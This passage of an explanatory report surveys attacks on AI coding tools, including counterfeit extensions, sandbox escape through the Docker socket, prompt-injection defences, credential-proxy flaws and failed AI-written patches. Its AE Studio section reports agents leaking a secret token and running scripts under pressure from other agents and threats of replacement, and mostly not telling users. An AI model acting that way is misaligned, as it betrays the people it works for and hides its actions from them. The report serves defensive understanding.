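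Sharma also said, "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real." He recommends watching what an extension does, because a coding extension has no reason to add login keys. Manifold sells security for AI agents, so this advice suits its business, but he is right about publishers.

More often, attackers have imitated a trusted name. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake programming extension in Cursor, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. The fake ranked above the real extension in Open VSX's search results, probably because its makers had updated it more recently. The group then published two dozen more within a month, and its written plan included inflating downloads to 50,000 as "social proof", according to Cybernews' *Major crypto influencers fall victim to this scam targeting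 vibe coders*.

This kind of attack continues. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026) reports 77 counterfeits in one week spanning July and August 2026. Trend Micro found that within a day of Anthropic accidentally publishing Claude Code's source code in March, criminals were offering malware disguised as the leaked program. The number of victims is hard to establish. The Eclipse Foundation, which operates Open VSX, explains in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that the attackers' own bots made many of the 35,800 reported downloads of malicious extensions.

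### Have attackers used flaws that researchers disclosed?

Confirmed attacks on coding tools through flaws that researchers had already published are much harder to find. One possible case involves extension names. The firm Koi found that Cursor, Windsurf, Antigravity and Trae recommended extensions that did not exist in Open VSX, so an attacker could register a missing name and wait for the editor to suggest it (Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*). In the forum thread *Flawed extension scanning*, a Cursor user reported that someone had registered the name of an extension the user had in Visual Studio Code, and that Cursor installed the malicious extension with that name when it copied the user's extensions over. This is one person's report, and the attacker may not have known about Koi's research.

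Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, but attackers may also have easier targets. LiteLLM, a program that companies use to connect their systems to AI models, often runs on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Attackers exploited one of its flaws within 36 hours of disclosure (SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*). A coding tool runs on a laptop, and an attacker first has to get it to read a hostile file or web page.

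### Could outside testing have prevented the attacks?

Testing could have prevented the problem with extension names, and Koi found it by examining the editors. A vendor can stop recommending a missing extension or reserve its name.

Testing the tools would not have stopped the fake extensions, which exploited no flaw in the editor, or revealed the tampered Claude Code extension in advance. A researcher who examined Claude Code on October 28 would have found nothing wrong, because the weakness was somewhere in the marketplace, which researchers may not attack without permission. Novee's tests of build systems suggest that testing beyond the tools themselves can be useful, because they showed that an outsider could have altered Gemini CLI's source code. A similar test of Amazon's release process might have exposed the gap that the hacker used in 2025.

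Customers can protect themselves from tampered updates by waiting before they install new versions. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a short review period, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. A one-day delay would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, and a three-day delay would have avoided the one from Amazon. But the faster route works only if the vendor announces that an update fixes a security flaw. If the vendor fixes a flaw silently, a company that follows this advice stays vulnerable until the review period ends.

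### What the new defences cost

Vendors have responded to reports mainly by adding barriers around the model. The sandbox is the strongest of these, but it interferes with tasks that require something outside it.

Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* describes how an agent can act outside its own sandbox if it can reach the background service of Docker, which many developers use to run programs in isolated containers. OpenAI replied that Codex blocks this kind of connection unless the developer allows it. The company paid for the report, marked it informational and declined to issue a CVE. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Blocking the connection is the better default, but a developer who needs the agent to work with Docker then has to allow it, which removes the protection.

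Claude Code now shows a file's real location when a symbolic link points to a sensitive file. This barely inconveniences developers, but they still have to read the warning, and it doesn't help when a hijacked agent describes a command misleadingly, as one did in Antigravity.

The confirmations that Copilot and Kiro added for edits to sensitive settings files also cause little disruption, because agents rarely touch those files in ordinary work. But the vendor has to know which files are dangerous and check each edit completely, which Copilot at first failed to do.

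Vendors also try to treat outside text with more suspicion. Anthropic, for example, uses probes that scan tool results for injected instructions. These checks use computing time and can flag harmless text, and their results are still guesses about what the text means.

The strictest protections are often optional. Antigravity's Secure Mode is a separate setting, and Cursor still shipped with workspace trust off in July 2026. Claude Code's default auto mode uses a classifier to make many of the decisions the developer would otherwise make. That is probably safer for people who would have approved everything and less safe for those who read the approval prompts carefully.

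### An agent that trades a secret for help

TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes how the technology company AE Studio tested whether coding agents would keep a secret when other agents offered them help. Nine agents, each with a different model, had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each held a secret token and was explicitly told not to share it. The agents could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but joining required posting the token and running an installation script.

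AE Studio ran this 181 times and compared the results with those from an ordinary help forum. In some runs it also told the agent that this was its last attempt and that a different agent would replace it if it failed. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* also describes a smaller test in which the forum was not explicitly mentioned. The article is unsigned, so it is a weaker source.

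| Condition | Posted the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |
| Forum with 24 other agents (181 runs) | 15% | 24% |
| Without the threat of replacement | no figure | 19% |
| With the threat of replacement | no figure | 34% |
| Forum not explicitly mentioned (49 runs) | 6% | 10% |

The comparison with the ordinary forum suggests that the demands and pressure, rather than access to a forum, caused most of the leaks. The smaller test is closer to normal work and had lower rates, but those rates are based on only three leaks and five script runs.

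DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that companies can run themselves, accounted for most of the leaked secrets. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 have no complete score because their providers' content filters cut the runs short. Price is a poor explanation for the leaks, although TechRadar attributes them to cheaper models. GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million input tokens, which is closer to GPT-6.1-Sol's $2 than to DeepSeek V4 Flash's $0.30.

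The agents rarely told the user what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that posted the token, eight said so unprompted and all admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 said so unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals exceed what the percentages for the 181 runs imply (about 27 leaks and 43 script runs), so they probably include other runs. A developer who reads only the agent's final summary would usually miss the leak.

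The trial shows that a written instruction is a poor way to protect a key. It tested models in a staged situation, so it doesn't measure how often a commercial tool leaks secrets. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, advises people to assume that outsiders can reach anything the model can, and to store secrets somewhere else.

### When the protection has a flaw of its own

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small isolated virtual machines, follows that advice. The agent never holds the real passwords or keys. When it contacts a service such as GitHub, a separate program on the developer's computer adds the credentials to the request.

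Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found that this program did not reliably enforce the list of approved destinations. Someone who changed a third-party "kit", a package that sets up an agent, could send the developer's keys to a new address without triggering a new approval request. PCQuest reports that the flaw affected credentials for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google and Cursor. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and the published findings do not confirm that it was widely exploited.

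The agent could stay inside its virtual machine throughout this attack. As with the plugins in Plugin4Shell and the folders that Mindgard studied, the developer had approved one version and the approval carried over to a changed one. Enforcing the approval on every request would fix this, and the user would see an extra question only when a kit wants to send keys somewhere new. Docker's design still seems better than giving the agent the keys, since the agent in AE Studio's test could leak its token just by posting it.

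### Patches that don't hold

AI can also write the fixes, and these can fail. Researchers at the security company TrendAI reported a flaw in LiteLLM, then bypassed the fix in less than a second, according to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine. The project's change history showed that AI had helped write the patch. TrendAI says the patch failed because language models tend to choose the common, well-documented fix, which can stop one particular attack but leave the underlying weakness in place.

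The flaw lets a logged-in user run commands on the computer that hosts LiteLLM. CISA had already added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws in June (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). TrendAI's decoy servers recorded attackers using it to look for cloud passwords.

This is a single patch, and people write incomplete patches too, as the returning Git flaw in Claude Code shows. A fair comparison would need many patches of both kinds, each tested against the original attack and variations of it. Installations that haven't been updated may be a greater worry. TrendAI found 4,459 LiteLLM installations exposed to the internet, and 65% of them, about 2,900, ran a version older than the patch, so its quality made no difference to them.

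### Developers who approve everything

Most of the new barriers rely on the developer to approve an action, and many developers would rather not be asked. Liu and colleagues call it understandable that people let an agent work without approval, because they want its speed. As a compromise, some tools have a list of commands that may run without approval. In Cursor before version 2.3, though, some commands built into the shell ran without approval even when that list was empty.

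Criminals have exploited coding agents that act without asking permission. In a campaign known as s1ngularity, malicious software packages searched victims' computers for passwords and keys, and also used any coding agent they found there to help with the search. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* blames the modes that skip permission checks, and Docker sells a sandbox as the remedy. That blame is a little overstated, because the malware was already running with the developer's permissions and could have done the whole search itself. But an agent that asked first would at least have given the victim a chance to notice.

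Developers also install skills (extra instructions for their agents) written by strangers. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from public catalogues and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them, according to Liu and colleagues. Of the skills it confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with ordinary malware. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill in those catalogues without a security review.

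### A healthy process, or features first?

The many reports of flaws may be a sign that testing and disclosure work. Researchers find flaws, vendors fix most of the well-documented ones, and some fixes remove a whole route of attack, as when Microsoft stopped hidden text from turning off Copilot's approval prompts. They may also be a sign that vendors release features before checking them, since Antigravity launched with flaws already known from Windsurf.

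Both accounts are partly true, but they apply to different flaws. For prompt injection, a steady stream of reports and stronger barriers is about the best anyone could expect. The features-first account better explains flaws that let a project run a command before the developer agrees.

Developers may face more risk overall even if each version is safer than the last. Agents' share of GitHub's pull requests more than doubled between March and September 2026. If an attack became half as likely to succeed in a session but the number of sessions more than doubled, there would be more victims.
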